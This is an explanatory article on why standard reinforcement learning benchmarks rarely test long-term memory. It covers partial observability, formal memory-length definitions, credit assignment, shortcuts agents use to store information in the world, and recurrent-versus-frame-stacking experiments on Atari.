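# Evaluating long-term memory in reinforcement learning agents: why standard benchmarks rarely test it

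## Partial observability and the need for memory

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from rewards and penalties. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks such as video games, mazes and simulated robots. In many of these tasks, the program observes only part of its world at any moment, such as the view from where it stands but not the room it left a minute ago. It may need memory to act well, but a high score is often poor evidence that it remembers anything. A program with no memory can still score well on some tasks that hide a good deal of information, and a program can fail a memory task for reasons unrelated to memory. Evaluations of long-term memory try to distinguish these cases.

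### Agents, states and observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* interacts with an *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as an image or a short list of numbers, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that may be zero or negative. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end, such as a single game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. This sum is usually discounted, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. After 500 steps it is worth less than 0.01, which makes it difficult to train an agent to remember something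 for that long. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For each state and action, the transition function gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function gives the expected reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. An agent that sees the state therefore needs no memory, since some fixed mapping from states to actions performs as well as any policy can.

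*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) covers the case where the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations and an observation function to the four parts of a Markov decision process. The observation function gives the probability of each observation for every action and resulting state. The agent receives the observation in place of the state. The paper's example is a robot in an office building where many hallway junctions look alike. If the robot maps each view directly to an action, it does the same thing at every junction that looks the same, so it cannot navigate reliably.

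Partial observability means that the current observation leaves out some information about the state that affects what happens next. The *history* is the full record of observations and actions in the episode so far. A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone.

### The Tiger problem

The same paper includes a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent may also listen, for a reward of −1, and hear a growl from the left or the right. The growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger behind a random door, and the growl on that step gives no information about where the tiger is.

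At the start, both positions are equally likely. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After a second growl from the left, Bayes' rule gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average after one growl, but about +6.7 after two. In every row of the following table, the agent has just heard a growl from the left.

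| What happened since the start | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growl left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Growl left, growl left | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open the right-hand door |
| Growl right, growl left | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| Opened a door, growl left | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |

The second row differs from the others in its history, but not in its current observation. The last row shows why the history has to include the agent's own actions as well as what it heard.

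The agent need not store the whole history, however. It can keep a *belief state*, the probability of each state given the history, and revise it at every step. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of a state s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T is the transition function and O the observation function. In words: work out where the world has probably moved, then weight each possibility by how well it accounts for the new observation. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent which has it can gain nothing further from the past. In the Tiger problem it comes down to a tally. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has growled twice more on one side than on the other. If the growls are right only 65% of the time, the required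 margin rises from two to five, and the agent needs a larger memory for what is otherwise the same task.

A memoryless policy can use only the latest growl, so it picks the safe door at most 85% of the time and opening a door gives an average reward of −6.5 at best. It does better to listen forever, for a reward of −1 per step. The tallying policy listens about 2.7 times per round and then earns 6.7 on average when it opens a door. Including the listening penalties, its average reward is about 1.1 per step.

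### How badly a memoryless policy can do

A gap of two points per step is modest, but Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that the gap has no upper limit, even when the agent confuses only two states. Their example has two identical-looking states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. Which action is rewarded differs between the two states.

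An agent that sees the state collects R at every step, for a return of R/(1 − γ). A deterministic memoryless policy always receives the same observation, so it must repeat one action forever. At best it gains R once and then loses R at every later step, for a return of R − γR/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is −8, against 10 for the agent that sees the state. The difference, 2γR/(1 − γ), grows without bound as R increases. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss at each step is better, with an expected return of 0. Alternating the actions is better still, returning 8 with the same values even if the first step goes wrong. This takes only one bit of memory, to record the last action.

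The proof shows that in the worst case, an agent without memory can do arbitrarily worse on a partially observable task than one with memory. It leaves open whether this happens in any commonly used task. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, a paper on giving agents memory bits they can write to, reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable domains, though finding the best one is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every instance). So knowing that a benchmark is partially observable tells us little about how well it tests memory.

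### Stacked frames, recurrent networks and transformers

Agents can rarely compute exact beliefs outside small examples. They would need a correct model of their environment, and even with one the computation is generally intractable. Most current agents are instead neural networks that learn from experience what to remember.

The simplest way to handle partial observability is *frame stacking*. The deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen, receives the last four screens together as one input. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses Pong to explain why: one screen shows where the ball is, but it takes several to show where it is going. Stacking makes such a game effectively fully observable, but the agent loses any information that appeared only before the last four frames. Much of the partial observability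 in benchmarks can also be resolved with only a short memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that in half of the popular control tasks that mask some of a simulated robot's sensor readings, a few earlier steps are enough to recover the missing velocities.

A *recurrent network* carries an internal state, a vector of numbers, from one step to the next, updating it with each new input. A policy built on such a network is called a recurrent policy. The two common kinds of recurrent network are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both have gates, learned switches that control how much of the old state survives each step. Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM into DQN and gave it one screen at a time, in a version of Pong that blanked each screen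 with probability one half. The network learned to play well, and single units came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. On ordinary Atari games, it had no systematic advantage over DQN with a stack of frames, as one would expect where four frames already suffice.

Like the belief update, the recurrent update turns an old summary into a new one. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when each state leads to a single definite next state, a linear recurrence can reproduce the logarithms of the beliefs, up to a final normalisation. In the Tiger problem, for example, the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Each growl from the left adds ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left, and each growl from the right subtracts the same amount, so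 the agent only needs to remember a running sum.

A recurrent network does not necessarily learn everything it could represent. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) identifies two obstacles. The fixed size of the internal state limits what information gets through, and signals that pass through the recurrence many times tend to shrink or explode. For example, a signal that keeps 90% of its strength at each step has about 0.003% left after 100 steps.

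A *transformer* avoids the bottleneck by reading a window of past steps directly and learning which of them to attend to. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, define an agent's *context length* as the largest number of past steps it can process at once. For a transformer this is the size of the window. For a recurrent network that takes one step at a time it is 1, although the internal state lets information from much earlier get through. The same task may therefore test different things in different agents. If a cue appears 50 steps before the decision that depends on it, a transformer with a window of 100 has only to look it up, while a recurrent network has to carry it. Cherepanov and colleagues count the first as short-term memory and the second as long-term memory, and warn that careless experiments mistake the one for the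 other. (Some transformers also store internal states from earlier windows. One of these, the Gated Transformer-XL, still lacks an explicit means of selective forgetting, according to Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*.)

Training a recurrent network fully means tracing each error back through every earlier step of the sequence, so the computation and storage required grow with the sequence's length. Truncated backpropagation through time, which Williams and Peng introduced in 1990, traces each error back only a fixed number of steps, T; *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) describes the resulting gradients as biased towards short-term dependencies. Truncation is nevertheless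 the standard method for recurrent agents, according to *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the designer has to fix T in advance, although a large T makes the gradients erratic.

Suppose a cue appears at step 1, the choice comes at step 100, and backpropagation is truncated to T = 20 steps. The error at the choice propagates back only to about step 80, so it does not reach the computation that should have stored the cue. The network may still succeed, because its state carries forward past the truncation point, and Hausknecht and Stone mention evidence that LSTMs trained on short spans can handle longer ones. But if it fails, the cause may be the truncation length rather than an inability to hold one bit for a hundred steps.

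### Four claims about memory

Atari games count points on very different scales, so researchers use the *human-normalised score* to compare and average results across games. This is the agent's score minus that of random play, divided by a human player's score minus that of random play. If random play earns 200 points, a human 5,200 and the agent 3,200, the agent's human-normalised score is 60%. Random play scores 0% and the human 100%, but an agent can score well above that. The score is not evidence about memory, because faster reflexes can let an agent match a human who remembers.

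To get from a score to a conclusion about memory, one needs some or all of these claims:

1. The task hides part of the state.
2. Doing well at the task requires memory.
3. Memory is what limits a given agent's score.
4. The task isolates memory from exploration (trying things out in order to learn about them), credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward), perception, and generalisation to situations absent from training.

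People often run them together, but none follows from the one before it.

A task can hide the state without requiring memory. In a modified Tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door before every growl, the agent hears a growl at every step, and the penalty for opening the wrong door is only 10. The agent never knows for certain where the tiger is, but earlier growls do not help because the tiger has since moved at random. Opening the door opposite the latest growl gives an average reward of 7 per step, and memory cannot improve on that. Zhao and colleagues give a general two-state version, in which the best possible estimate of the state depends only on the current observation once the state changes completely at random.

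Even when a task requires memory to do well, something else may limit an agent's score. For example, an agent might have to open a safe whose four-digit code is written on a slip of paper in a drawer in another room. No agent can open the safe reliably without remembering the code, but one that never opens the drawer scores zero. The task is not *memory-limited* for that agent, meaning that improving its memory alone would not raise its score.

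*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a similar case, in which poor exploration could be mistaken for poor memory. In one of its tasks, MiniGrid-MemoryS13, an agent must note an object near its starting point and later use it to choose between two directions. The agent sees only a patch of three by three cells, so it has to search for the object. Agents with a GRU, an LSTM or a newer network called RetNet succeeded 49 to 50% of the time, which is chance. Adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar observations raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points without any change to the memory networks, which shows that these networks could already hold the cue. Other networks, including Mamba-2, rose above chance without the added reward, so a plain comparison of architectures would have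 attributed to memory a gap that better exploration could close.

A second task in the same study had a different outcome. The agent had to discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it each time a false step sent it back. The same bonus raised an agent with a network called GatedDeltaNet from 17% to 63%, but raised the LSTM agent only from 14% to 17%, and a memoryless agent fell from 6% to nearly zero. Once exploration was addressed, performance depended mostly on the choice of memory network. Whether a task is memory-limited therefore depends on both the task and the agent.

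Finally, memory may limit an agent's score on a task that does not isolate memory. Suppose a delivery robot reads the names on office doors through a camera and later brings each parcel to the right door. It scores 50. A perfect record of everything it has read would raise its score to 70, so the task is memory-limited for this robot. A sharper camera with the same memory would raise its score to 65. If another robot scores 65, it may have a better memory or a better camera. The camera is a *confound*, something other than memory that could explain the difference in score. To rule it out, the designer must make the names trivially easy to read or give both robots the same view of them. The designer must also rule out differences in exploration, credit assignment and generalisation.

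Scores also depend on the agents tested. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, criticizes earlier benchmarks for assessing memory only through the performance of particular architectures, which does not measure how much past information a task requires. How far back an agent must remember, the *memory length*, is a property of the task, and one can define it before training any agent.

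## How much memory a task requires: formal definitions

In a simple memory task, an agent walks down a corridor with a lamp at the entrance and two doors at the far end. The lamp's colour, red or green, indicates which door leads to a reward. The agent sees the lamp only at the first step and chooses a door at step T, so it needs the last T observations to choose well. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into definitions for any partially observable task and used them to estimate how much memory some thirty tasks require.

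### Four memory lengths

Let h(t) be the full history at step t, and h(t, n) its most recent part, which consists of the last n observations and the actions between them. With n = 1, only the current observation remains. Each of the four lengths is the smallest n for which an equation holds at every step and for every history:

- *Reward memory length*, m_reward: E[r | h(t), a] = E[r | h(t, n), a]. The last n observations predict the immediate reward r of an action a as well as the full history does.
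- *Transition memory length*, m_transit: P(o′ | h(t), a) = P(o′ | h(t, n), a). The last n observations predict the next observation o′ as well as the full history does.
- *Policy memory length*, l_mem(π): π(a | h(t)) = π(a | h(t, n)). The choices of the policy π depend on nothing older than the last n observations.
- *Value memory length*, l_value(π): Q(h(t), a) = Q(h(t, n), a), where Q is the expected return from taking action a and following π afterwards.

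The reward and transition lengths describe a task, while the policy and value lengths describe a policy. A task's memory length is the policy memory length of its optimal policy, or the shortest such length if it has several. In the corridor, this length is T. Policy memory length can be shorter than context length. A transformer that can read 1,000 steps but bases its choices on only the last two has a context length of 1,000 and a policy memory length of 2.

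### An upper bound on memory length

To measure a task's memory length directly, one would have to know an optimal policy, and usually nobody does. The main theorem of Ni and colleagues gives an upper bound that depends only on the rules of the task. If π* is the optimal policy with the shortest memory length, then

l_mem(π*) ≤ l_value(π*) ≤ max(m_reward, m_transit).

The first of the proof's two steps bounds how much history is needed to predict a policy's return. The return depends on the immediate reward, the next observation, the policy's next action, and the rewards, observations and actions that follow. Predicting the immediate reward requires m_reward observations, and predicting the next observation requires m_transit. The next action depends on l_mem(π) observations, but one of them has yet to arrive, so only l_mem(π) − 1 are in the past. Later rewards, observations and actions depend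 on even fewer of the observations already seen. Therefore, for any policy π, l_value(π) is at most the largest of m_reward, m_transit and l_mem(π) − 1.

The second step shows that the shortest optimal policy never uses more history than its values depend on. If it did, a policy that always picks the action with the highest value would need less history and do at least as well, so the original would not be the shortest. Together, the two steps show that l_mem(π*) is at most the largest of m_reward, m_transit and l_mem(π*) − 1. Since l_mem(π*) cannot be at most l_mem(π*) − 1, it must be at most the larger of m_reward and m_transit.

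A task can require memory because of either its transitions or its rewards. In Memory Maze, where an agent collects coloured balls in a set order, the reward depends only on the current observation and action, and the need for memory comes from the layout of the maze. In bsuite's Memory Length task, each observation is random and independent of the others, so the transition length is 1, but the final reward depends on the first observation.

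The bound can also be much too high. Suppose a game is changed so that the agent receives all its points at the last step instead of as it earns them. The last reward now depends on the whole episode, so m_reward = T. But the points already earned are the same whatever the agent does next, so they cannot affect which action is best. If the game needed no memory before the change, it still needs none. Ni and colleagues prove this and apply it to a set of simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, for which the bound is 1,000 and the true memory length is at most 1.

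Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, observed the same thing in training. Their agents saw a random number at each step and had to identify which of eight intervals it fell into, but the reward for each answer arrived k steps late. Scores fell as k grew, but networks with memory did no better than a network without it, so the falling scores alone might have wrongly suggested that the task required memory.

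### Credit assignment length

Late rewards do make credit assignment harder. To measure this, let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected discounted sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. The credit assignment length at h is the smallest n for which some best action has a higher Gₙ than every action that is not best. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest of these lengths over all histories the policy can encounter. A task's credit assignment length is the smallest achieved by any optimal policy.

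For example, an agent can either pick up a coin for an immediate reward of 1 or press a switch that gives a reward of 5 at the fourth step. The coin gives more reward over one, two or three steps, but the switch gives more over four, so the credit assignment length is 4 (ignoring discounting). If a task gives no reward until its last step, the credit assignment length is T. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn values, carries information about a reward back one step per update, and the credit assignment length is the number of these updates needed before the best action has the highest estimated value.

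A task can have a long memory length and a short credit assignment length. Suppose the agent in the corridor incurs a small penalty whenever it fails to move forward. Every mistake then affects its reward immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is still T. If the lamp is instead one step behind the starting point, the agent must first step back to see it. That step brings no benefit until the agent reaches the doors, so both lengths are T. Ni and colleagues call these two tasks the Passive and the Active T-Maze.

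### What existing tasks require

The table below gives some of their estimates, which they worked out by hand from each task's rules. The "bound" is the larger of the reward and transition memory lengths.

| Task | What the agent must do | Longest episode | Memory length | Bound | Credit assignment length | Long-range demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | Choose a door by a cue seen at the start | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | Memory |
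| Autoencode | Watch a series of cards, then repeat it in reverse | 311 | 311 | 311 | 1 | Memory |
| Umbrella Length | Make a first choice that decides the final reward | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | Credit assignment |
| Active T-Maze | Go to see the cue, then choose a door | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | Both |
| PyBullet-P | Control a simulated robot from positions without velocities | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | Short | Neither |
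| MiniGrid-Memory | Find an object, then pick its match at a junction | 1,445 | At most 51 | 1,445 | At most 51 | Neither |
| Repeat First | Name the first card at every step | 831 | 2 | 831 | 1 | Neither |

Some tasks designed to test memory also test credit assignment. A T-maze from 2001 resembles the passive version but has no penalty for stepping backwards, which raises its credit assignment length to nearly the whole episode. An agent that fails this task may have forgotten the cue or never learned which of its actions mattered.

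The entries for MiniGrid-Memory and Repeat First are surprising. MiniGrid-Memory has a memory length of at most 51 in an episode of up to 1,445 steps. In its 17-by-17 version, the agent starts somewhere in a corridor with the object at one end and the junction at the other. In the worst case it walks the length of the corridor, walks back and then turns into a side passage, which adds up to three side lengths, or 3 × 17 = 51 steps. The reward memory length is still as long as the episode, because an agent could look at the object, wander for 1,300 steps and only then choose, although an efficient agent would never do this.

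Repeat First comes from POPGym, a suite of partially observable tasks. The agent sees a new card at each step and earns a reward for naming the first one, so even at step 831 the reward depends on step 1. But the memory length is only 2, because an agent can name the first card when it sees it and then repeat its previous action at every later step.

This solution is fragile because after one wrong answer the agent would copy the error for the rest of the episode, whereas an agent that remembered the card could correct itself. An agent that errs at 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. Agents in training often take random actions to explore, so many of them may learn to remember the card anyway. But the estimate of 2 shows that a perfect score does not prove that an agent remembered it.

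### Comparing the gap with the agent's context length

The line that Cherepanov and colleagues draw between short-term and long-term memory depends on the agent's context length as well as on the task, and they give an exact rule for it. Suppose an event begins at step t_e and lasts for another Δt steps, and a decision at step t_r depends on it. The gap between them, which they call the correlation horizon, is

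ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1.

ξ is the number of steps from the agent's last sight of the event to its decision, including both ends. A task tests short-term memory if ξ is at most the agent's context length K, and long-term memory if ξ is greater than K.

In one version of MiniGrid-Memory, the agent sees the object only at step 1 and chooses at step 22, so ξ = 22 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 22. An agent with K = 22 can read steps 1 to 22 when it chooses, including the one that showed the object. An agent with K = 14 can read only steps 9 to 22, so it needs some other way to retain the object. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a transformer with no such mechanism under both settings, and it succeeded only with K = 22.

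When the corridor's length varied from episode to episode, the failure no longer showed in the scores. The gap now ranged from 7 to 22 steps, and the agent with K = 14 scored well too. If all sixteen gaps were equally likely, half of them would fit inside its window, and an agent that looked up the object in those cases and guessed in the rest would succeed 75% of the time without any long-term memory.

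A task therefore tests only long-term memory if the agent's context length is shorter than the task's smallest gap, and only short-term memory if the context length is at least as long as the largest gap. In between, it tests both. Many tasks have a wide range of gaps. They run from 2 to 104 steps in the easiest version of Autoencode, and from 2 to 2,055 in ViZDoom-Two-Colors, a task in a 3D game. Because the smallest gap in both is 2, they test only long-term memory when the agent takes in one step at a time, as a recurrent network does.

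By this rule, an agent that sets a record for remembering over a long span may be using only short-term memory. Ni and colleagues solved T-mazes of 1,500 steps with a transformer whose window was also 1,500 steps. Long-term memory also doesn't guarantee a better score. When Cherepanov and colleagues trained and tested agents on T-mazes of length 300, a transformer whose window covered the whole episode always succeeded, while an LSTM succeeded 87% of the time. The LSTM did better only when tested on corridors longer than any in training, where the transformer failed.

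Ni and colleagues separate credit assignment from memory, but Cherepanov and colleagues treat both as the ability to connect events at different times. An agent that fails a long-term memory test under Cherepanov and colleagues' definition may have a credit assignment problem, so both the gap and the credit assignment length are worth calculating.

### What the lengths leave out

Nobody has a practical way to compute memory lengths for arbitrary tasks. In the worst case, the computation required is proportional to (|O| + |A|)ᵀ, where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions and T is the number of steps. With four observations, four actions and only 50 steps, that is 8⁵⁰, or more than 10⁴⁵. Credit assignment length takes far less computation if the states are visible, on the order of ten million operations for 1,000 states, four actions and 50 steps. Because memory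 length is so hard to compute, the estimates in the table come from reasoning about the rules, and Ni and colleagues could describe the memory length of some complicated tasks only as "long".

The lengths also don't measure memory capacity. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent must remember one bit for 1,500 steps. Autoencode lasts only 311 steps, but the cards are shown during about half of them, so the agent must remember the order of about 155 cards. Measured by length, the T-Maze is almost five times as demanding, even though the agent has to store far less information.

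Wang and colleagues describe a task's memory demand more finely than a single length does, by giving the set of past steps that together predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. If an agent must repeat what it saw four steps ago, the memory length is 5, but the set contains only the present step and the one four steps back. The agent still has to hold the observations in between, because it will need each of them later. Wang and colleagues also divide the information among the steps in the set. Suppose the next observation is 1 if two coin flips, seen three and seven steps ago, came out differently, and 0 otherwise. Neither flip is informative alone, but together they supply one bit. Averaging over the two orders in which one could learn them gives each flip half a bit, which Wang and colleagues write as the polynomial ½x³ + ½x⁷. The calculation takes so much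 computation that they use it mainly for small artificial tasks. The description also doesn't cover whether an agent must overwrite old information with new, a separate ability that Shchendrigin and colleagues study.

Noise causes a different problem because the definitions require exact equality for every possible history, however improbable. In the Tiger problem, the best policy listens until one side is ahead by two growls. Suppose the growls alternate between left and right for a long time, then two in a row come from the left. If the first growl came from the left, the left is now ahead by two and the agent should open the right-hand door. If the first came from the right, the left is ahead by only one and the agent should listen again. No fixed number of recent steps always distinguishes these cases, so the memory length is as long as the episode. But two successive growls disagree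 only 25.5% of the time, and about one round in a million lasts more than 20 growls, so an agent that remembered a few dozen steps would earn almost as much reward as one that remembered everything.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that every observation is at least somewhat informative, meaning that substantially different beliefs about the state imply substantially different distributions of observations. Under this assumption, an agent can forget everything before a recent window, start from a uniform belief and still end up close to the correct belief. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, the paper's upper bound on the expected error halves about every 11 steps. A near-optimal policy therefore needs a window that grows only logarithmically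 with the precision required. The lamp corridor violates the assumption because the view along the corridor is the same whichever colour the lamp was, so tasks like it test long-term memory better than tasks that only add noise.

Finally, the lengths describe optimal policies, not the agents that people train. An inefficient agent in MiniGrid-Memory may need to remember the object for several hundred steps because it takes that long to find the junction. Memory length also doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by forgetting, and an agent can do well while forgetting what an optimal policy would remember. In Passive Visual Match, an agent sees a colour, spends most of the episode collecting apples, and at the end earns a bonus for choosing the square of that colour. The memory length is the whole episode, up to 1,030 steps in the version that Ni and colleagues used. But the agent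 can collect apples without remembering the colour, and the longer the episode, the smaller the bonus is as a share of the total reward.

### Information stored in the world

In Repeat First, an agent can keep the answer in its own actions. More generally, an agent can store information outside its network, in anything that it will observe again. *Learning Policies with External Memory* does this deliberately, by adding memory bits to the agent's observation and actions that set and clear them. In one of its tasks, a cart must travel from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but cannot see whether it is loaded. At the points in between, it should go right if empty and left if loaded. The cart can do this with one bit, which it sets when unloading and clears when loading, by going right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. Most training runs found the shortest route.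 With enough bits, an agent with a memoryless policy can be optimal in any such task.

Agents also find ways to store information that their designers did not provide. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen, 10 to 100 frames apart, and then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. An agent with an LSTM was almost perfectly accurate. An agent with no recurrence also learned the task, though more slowly and less precisely, and it did worse on intervals absent from training. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path, and after the second it switched to another path that led to the target. When the interval was longer, its gaze moved further before switching and took longer to reach the target. Its view of the screen depended on where it was looking,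 so each observation also indicated how much time had passed.

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) look for such strategies in a simulated kitchen, where an agent must take soup out of an oven that has no visible timer. They count how many different sequences of actions the agent uses while it waits. If it repeats the same sequence from every starting position, its movements are probably serving as a clock. In the version that penalises taking the soup out too early or too late, a network without recurrence could time a single interval if the rules allowed some leeway, but only one training run succeeded when the timing had to be exact. In another version, where early attempts were not penalised, the network hardly timed anything and kept trying the oven until the soup was ready.

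Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier, as a folded page corner shows that somebody has read that far. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be deleted without losing information about what comes next. In their experiments, simple agents that saw only their present surroundings had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. With the shortest path marked on the ground, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. When agents left a fading trail of their own, an agent with the trail matched a larger one without it at one of the five sizes tested, 256 weights. "Capacity" in this study means the number of weights the agent learns, not how much it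 retains within an episode, so the results bear only indirectly on memory length.

If the lamp corridor is two lanes wide and the agent can see which lane it is in, it can take the left lane when the lamp is red and the right lane when it is green, stay in that lane, and pick the door on its own side at the end. The memory length then falls from T to 1, but the reward memory length remains T because the correct door still depends on the lamp, so a designer who relied on the upper bound would not notice the change. The Passive T-Maze prevents this with a corridor one cell wide and a penalty for any step that is not forward. In a more complicated environment, it is hard to rule out every such shortcut by analysis, but a designer can test for them by training an agent without memory. If that agent matches the best agents, the task does not require internal memory, even though the agent may still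 be using information from the past.

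## Atari and Procgen with the agent's memory removed

To test whether a task needs memory, researchers can train the same agent with and without a recurrent network and compare the scores. They can also train one recurrent agent and cut its memory during testing, for example by resetting its internal state every few steps. Researchers have tried both methods on Atari and have trained agents with and without memory on Procgen, a set of sixteen games with computer-generated levels.

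Training an agent without memory shows how well a memoryless policy can do, or at least how well that agent learned to do. Removing a trained agent's memory instead tests whether its choices depend on what it has stored. Even if they do, the agent might have learned an equally good memoryless policy if it had been trained without memory. Removing the memory can also disrupt the agent's behavior, because a network that has only started from a blank state at the beginning of a game may act strangely when its state is blanked in the middle.

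The results are hard to interpret unless the memoryless agent reaches the best possible score. Atari and Procgen results give reasons not to infer that a task needs memory because recurrence raises the score, or that it doesn't need memory because recurrence makes no difference.

### Stacked and flickering screens

The complete state of an Atari game fits into the console's 128 bytes of working memory, and the screen shows only part of it. Four successive screens usually make up the difference. Hausknecht and Stone went through the 49 games of the original DQN study and could not identify one that remained partially observable with four screens. (Blackjack would have qualified, because it hides the dealer's cards, but the emulator did not support it.)

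Hausknecht and Stone chose nine of these games and compared DQN with their LSTM version, which sees one screen at a time. To create a need for memory, they also used flickering versions of the same nine games and of Pong, in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. Judging the ball's direction in Pong takes at least two visible screens, which a stack of four contains only 69% of the time and a stack of ten 99% of the time. For Pong, they used a stack of ten and trained the LSTM with backpropagation over ten steps, so both networks had the same history to learn from.

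The table gives five of the ten games. Bold type marks the better score where the difference is statistically significant.

| Game | Ordinary, LSTM | Ordinary, stacked screens | Flickering, LSTM | Flickering, stacked screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | – | – | **12.1** | −9.9 |
| Frostbite | **2,875** | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | **6,923** | 618 | **1,686** |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
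| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the LSTM beat its opponent at flickering Pong and the stack lost. In the other nine flickering games, the only significant difference was in Beam Rider, where the stack did better. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that Pong was an outlier and that recurrence has no systematic benefit over stacking frames.

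The Frostbite result is harder to explain. The player jumps between moving icebergs to collect enough ice for an igloo, then enters it to reach the next level. Four screens are enough to make the game fully observable, yet the LSTM agent scored more than five times as much as the frame-stacking agent. The gap opened after about 12,000 episodes, when the LSTM agent began to get past the first level reliably. The advantage disappeared when the screens flickered, even though that version required more memory, perhaps because flickering made the first level too difficult for either agent.

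The experiment is weak evidence about long-term memory, since it compares two ways of using a short history. Hausknecht and Stone started the LSTM from a blank state at the beginning of every training sequence, which they note makes it harder to learn anything that spans more steps than the backpropagation covers. "Adding memory" can also mean different changes to the network, with different results. In trials on Beam Rider, the improvement was 709% when the LSTM replaced an existing layer and 418% when it sat between two existing layers. Adding a simple processing step after the LSTM in that middle position resulted in no improvement.

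They also ran a test-time comparison in which they removed some of the observations and left the memory intact. Agents trained on the nine ordinary games played them with flickering screens. Both kinds lost much of their score, but the LSTM agents kept a larger share at every rate of flickering. Recurrence therefore gave some protection against missing information, even in agents trained without flickering.

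### A large gain on games that hardly need memory

In 2019, *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues) reported a much larger effect. Its agent, R2D2, has an LSTM that learns from stored sequences of play, which many copies of the agent collect in parallel. On 57 Atari games, R2D2 reached a median human-normalised score of 1,920.6%, about four times the previous best, and exceeded human level in 52 of them. When trained without its LSTM, it reached a median of 589.2%.

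Recurrence more than tripled the median score on Atari games, which Kapturowski and colleagues describe as almost fully observable. If the gain from recurrence measured how much memory a benchmark requires, Atari would rank very high. On DMLab-30, which includes tasks designed around memory, the same agent only matched the best earlier result.

Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that recurrent training, besides supplying a memory, may help the network learn more useful internal representations of what is on the screen. They point to Breakout, where the LSTM helped although the game does not obviously require memory. This is plausible because, in a recurrent network, errors from several later steps help train the layers that process the current image. An LSTM also adds weights and gates, and lets the agent spread a long calculation over several steps. Removing the LSTM removes all of this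 along with the memory.

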